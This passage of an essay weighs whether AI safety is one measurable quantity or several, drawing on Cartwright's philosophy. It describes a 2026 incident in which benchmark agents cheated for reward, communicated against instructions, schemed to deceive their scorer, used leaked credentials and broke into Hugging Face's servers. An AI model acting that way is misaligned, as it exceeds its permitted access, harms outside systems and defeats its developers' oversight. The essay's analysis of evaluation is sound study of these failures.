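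Studies have found that some kinds of refusal tend to occur together and that training in one domain can change conduct in others, so there is some evidence of unity in how models behave. There is much less evidence for a single quantity that also includes capabilities and exposure. None of the studies discussed earlier compared total scores with serious incidents in actual use, which would be the equivalent of following the patients.

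Even a complete lack of evidence for unity would not show that safety is disunited. The studies could have failed to detect a real common factor because they included too few models or collected only one answer to each prompt. Evaluators who don't know whether biology and deception results have a common source are in much the same position as Lipton's "agnostic" about laws of nature.

The pluralist's best reply draws on Lipton's own suggestion that not knowing whether laws cover a region might be enough to support Cartwright's practical advice. If a company does not know whether a good biology result is evidence about deception, it has no good reason to let one offset the other. Evaluators who treat safety as several quantities when it is really one will do some unnecessary testing and may overlook a model that is slightly bad in every domain. Relying on a total when safety is really several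 quantities is the more serious mistake, because they may release a model with one catastrophic weakness. Neither mistake would matter much for a chatbot that only recommends films.

But the same agnosticism is a reason to keep looking for a common factor. Lipton observes that even someone who thinks the world is dappled can work as though there were more laws to find, since that may be the best way to find them. An evaluator could likewise publish an experimental total every quarter, compare it with later incidents, and keep it out of release decisions until it has shown some predictive value. The argument therefore goes too far in concluding that domain methods should replace the score. Its premises support only the weaker conclusion that nobody should rely on a total for a purpose it hasn't been tested for.

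### Scores as decision aids

Many people use a safety score as a shortcut, without claiming anything like a law. A parent may compare schools by their average exam results because it is quicker than visiting forty schools. The parent does not have to believe that school quality is a single underlying quantity. Similarly, a small business may use a safety score to cut a list of twenty models to three. If that is all a score is for, Cartwright's objections to universal laws seem irrelevant.

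This is probably the most damaging objection to the analogy, because it applies even if every premise is true. But it does not apply to every score. Saying that a model is the safest is a claim about the model, whatever the score was meant to be used for. A decision aid also still has to work. Suppose someone compared 100 pairs of models that companies had used on customer help desks, and found that in 70 of the pairs the model with the better score had caused fewer serious incidents. That would be a good reason to use the score when choosing a model for a help desk. It would be little reason to use it when choosing one for a hospital, where different errors matter.

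A pluralist can reply that if the score is treated as a decision aid, its makers no longer need evidence that it measures a real quantity, but they do need evidence that people who follow it choose better than they otherwise would. This fits Cartwright's view that a law only has to be true enough to support the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

The reply is less convincing when a score serves as a rule. When a town sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, it wants a limit that drivers can follow and the police can enforce, even though nothing special happens at 51. A company that promises not to release any model above a certain score could defend its choice in the same way. The pluralist then has to argue on practical grounds that separate limits would make a better rule, and Cartwright's philosophy is not much help with that.

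### Unity that developers build

The wind and gravity act on a banknote independently, and nobody designed them to work together. But a model's answers about viruses, computers and elections all come from one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers can also try to train it to behave well in the same ways on every subject. Cartwright expects regularities where people have built an arrangement to produce them, so she has no reason to deny that a developer could build a model whose safety in one domain is a reliable guide to its safety in others.

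The investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides some support for this. OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to get a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. None of these is specific to hacking. Communicating without permission and cheating by probing the systems around a task had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. One of the company's remedies is to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and for asking for help or stopping safely. If that works, it should help wherever a model meets an impossible task, in chemistry as well as in software.

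A pluralist can reply that a common origin does not make two things one quantity. A person's eyesight and blood pressure both depend on the same genes, yet an eye test is a poor guide to the risk of a stroke. Agents with the same parameters can also behave differently. Nearly all the agents in the break-in ran on one model, and while most of those on the agents' message board joined the attack, OpenAI quotes some that refused on ethical grounds. The hundredfold change in behaviour with different software and instructions is further evidence of this.

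Unity that someone has built into one model may disappear in the next if the training changes, and a competitor's models may lack it altogether, which would make comparisons between companies unreliable. It would also be unity of conduct only, because teaching a model to stop when a task is broken does not remove the information about viruses it learned in training. These are good reasons to ask for evidence about each new model, but not to expect the evidence to be negative. Here the analogy with nature makes disunity look more likely than it should.

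### Where one domain ends

To assess each domain separately, evaluators need to know what the domains are. Policy has strongly influenced the lists in use. OpenAI has four categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, but three in its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its own approach. AI self-improvement is a separate domain in the *Preparedness Framework*, but in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it is one of several possible sources of loss of control.

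The borders also depend on which dangers evaluators know how to test for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible before OpenAI counts a capability as relevant. OpenAI put capabilities it understood less well, such as self-replication without help, sandbagging and evading safety mechanisms, in a separate category for research. Setting thresholds only for measurable risks makes sense, but the resulting list partly reflects the tests available when OpenAI wrote it, and it may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

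A single domain can also be as mixed as safety is overall. The legal framework groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but OpenAI treats them differently. It builds safeguards mainly against chemical and biological threats, and tests for biological ones first because they could be the most severe. It says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that much of the difficulty is physical, such as obtaining fissile material. The reasoning that separates biology from hacking would also separate nuclear weapons from biology. It could then divide biology into viruses, bacteria and toxins, and work on viruses into separate laboratory steps, with no rule for where to stop.

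Dividing further makes each estimate less precise. Suppose evaluators can run only 1,000 test prompts and a model fails 20% of every kind. At the 95% confidence level, the margin of error on the overall failure rate is about 2.5 percentage points. If they divide the prompts equally among five domains, the margin for each is about 5.5 points, and with fifty subdomains it is about 17.5. A subdomain in which the model fails 5% of the time would then be hard to tell from one in which it fails 20%.

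A pluralist could adopt a practical rule: stop dividing risks when one result can substitute for another or when both would lead to the same action. If models that help with dangerous bacteria nearly always help with dangerous viruses too, and the same filter blocks both, one test is enough. This rule is sensible and fits Ruphy's objection that what counts as a nomological machine depends on the question people are asking. But accepting it means giving up the idea that the usual four or five domains are the natural units of risk. For some questions, such as whether to let a model work unsupervised at all, the right unit might be the whole model.

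### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, began as an ordinary test in one domain. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The company had reduced the usual safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. It had also intended to keep the agents apart from one another.

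METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could see one another's activity in a shared store of software packages. One put a request for help in a directory's name. Others replied, and within five days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

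Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these for full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. But some had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents began using a malicious dataset to extract files from the company's servers, and later they were able to run their own commands there. About 700 agents took part, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

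It is unclear which risk domain this incident belongs to. In its legal framework, OpenAI defines cyber offence mainly by how much a model helps malicious actors, and no malicious person was involved here. Loss of control fits better, because OpenAI's definition includes a model that evades its developer's controls. But the agents could do so much damage only because they were good at hacking, and the framework's highest level of cyber offence already includes attacks that a model organises by itself. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment.

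Someone could accept that both labels apply and still miss the danger, which depends on the product of how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed. Suppose a model attempts an unauthorised attack on 1% of difficult tasks and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so it carries out an attack on 1 task in 10,000. A later model attempts one on 5% of tasks and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, so it carries out an attack on 1 task in 100. The risk has grown a hundredfold, but the later model would still pass separate limits of 10% for attempts and 25% for success. Averaging the two percentages also understates the change, because the average rises only from 1% to 12.5%.

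Communication between the agents increased the risk. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a useful credential, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one agent finds one. If the agents are isolated, probably only one or two will have a credential, but if they share everything, all 1,200 can use whatever any of them finds. A test of a single agent, however accurate, would not measure this effect. METR thinks the group reached some goals that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

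The investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The roughly 1,300 records of agents' work were far too long to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberate deception by its AI assistants. Its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation in terms of four patterns is OpenAI's alone. Still, the messages themselves and the agreement between METR's account and OpenAI's make the main sequence of events hard to doubt.

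### Risks between domains

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh describe how interactions between parts of a system can cause harm, a process they call a cascade. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another AI service reads the messages and classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to the supposed crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress, even though each component could pass its own test.

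Neumann and Singh compare AI systems built from different organisations' components to a soup, an image they borrow from earlier work on AI supply chains. A cook can take the tomato out of a salad but not out of a soup, and sometimes a soup tastes wrong because of how the ingredients combine. The whole system is also hard to check because each organisation sees mainly the components it controls. Neumann and Singh want auditors to study how the components interact, in addition to testing models.

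Their subject is the components of a system, not risk domains, and the chatbot is an invented case. But the break-in at Hugging Face had much the same structure. The package store's makers had not designed it to keep users apart. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the company found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these. It had trained models to work together on other tasks, and it believes they carried this habit into situations where they were supposed to work alone. Together with the exposed credentials and the unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, these conditions turned a test of hacking ability into an actual attack.

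Cartwright's position differs most from an evaluator's in that she can say some events fall under no law and stop there, because a philosopher does not have to predict where the banknote will land. A company about to start tens of thousands of agents has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, including the risk of events outside its list of domains. If pluralism meant only giving a verdict on each domain, it would leave out some of the most important risks.

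The pluralist's best reply is to treat an interaction between domains as one more thing to test, with its own question and method. OpenAI's new test of how often models attack the systems around them during hacking tasks does this by measuring conduct where misbehaving requires hacking skill. A weighted average of separate hacking and conduct results can't replace such a test, because it doesn't measure what happens when the two combine. Cartwright's advice to use methods suited to the subject applies equally to a subject that spans two domains.

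But evaluators can't test every interaction. Five domains have 26 possible combinations of two or more, even before counting different tools, numbers of agents or companies. Somebody has to judge which ones deserve attention, and that requires people who know about several domains to talk to each other. OpenAI says one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it as a security incident did not understand how significant the messages were. The company fixed the security faults it knew about and restarted the tests. Those leaders needed to know what the other team had seen, and they couldn't have learned it from a total score or from a separate score for each domain.
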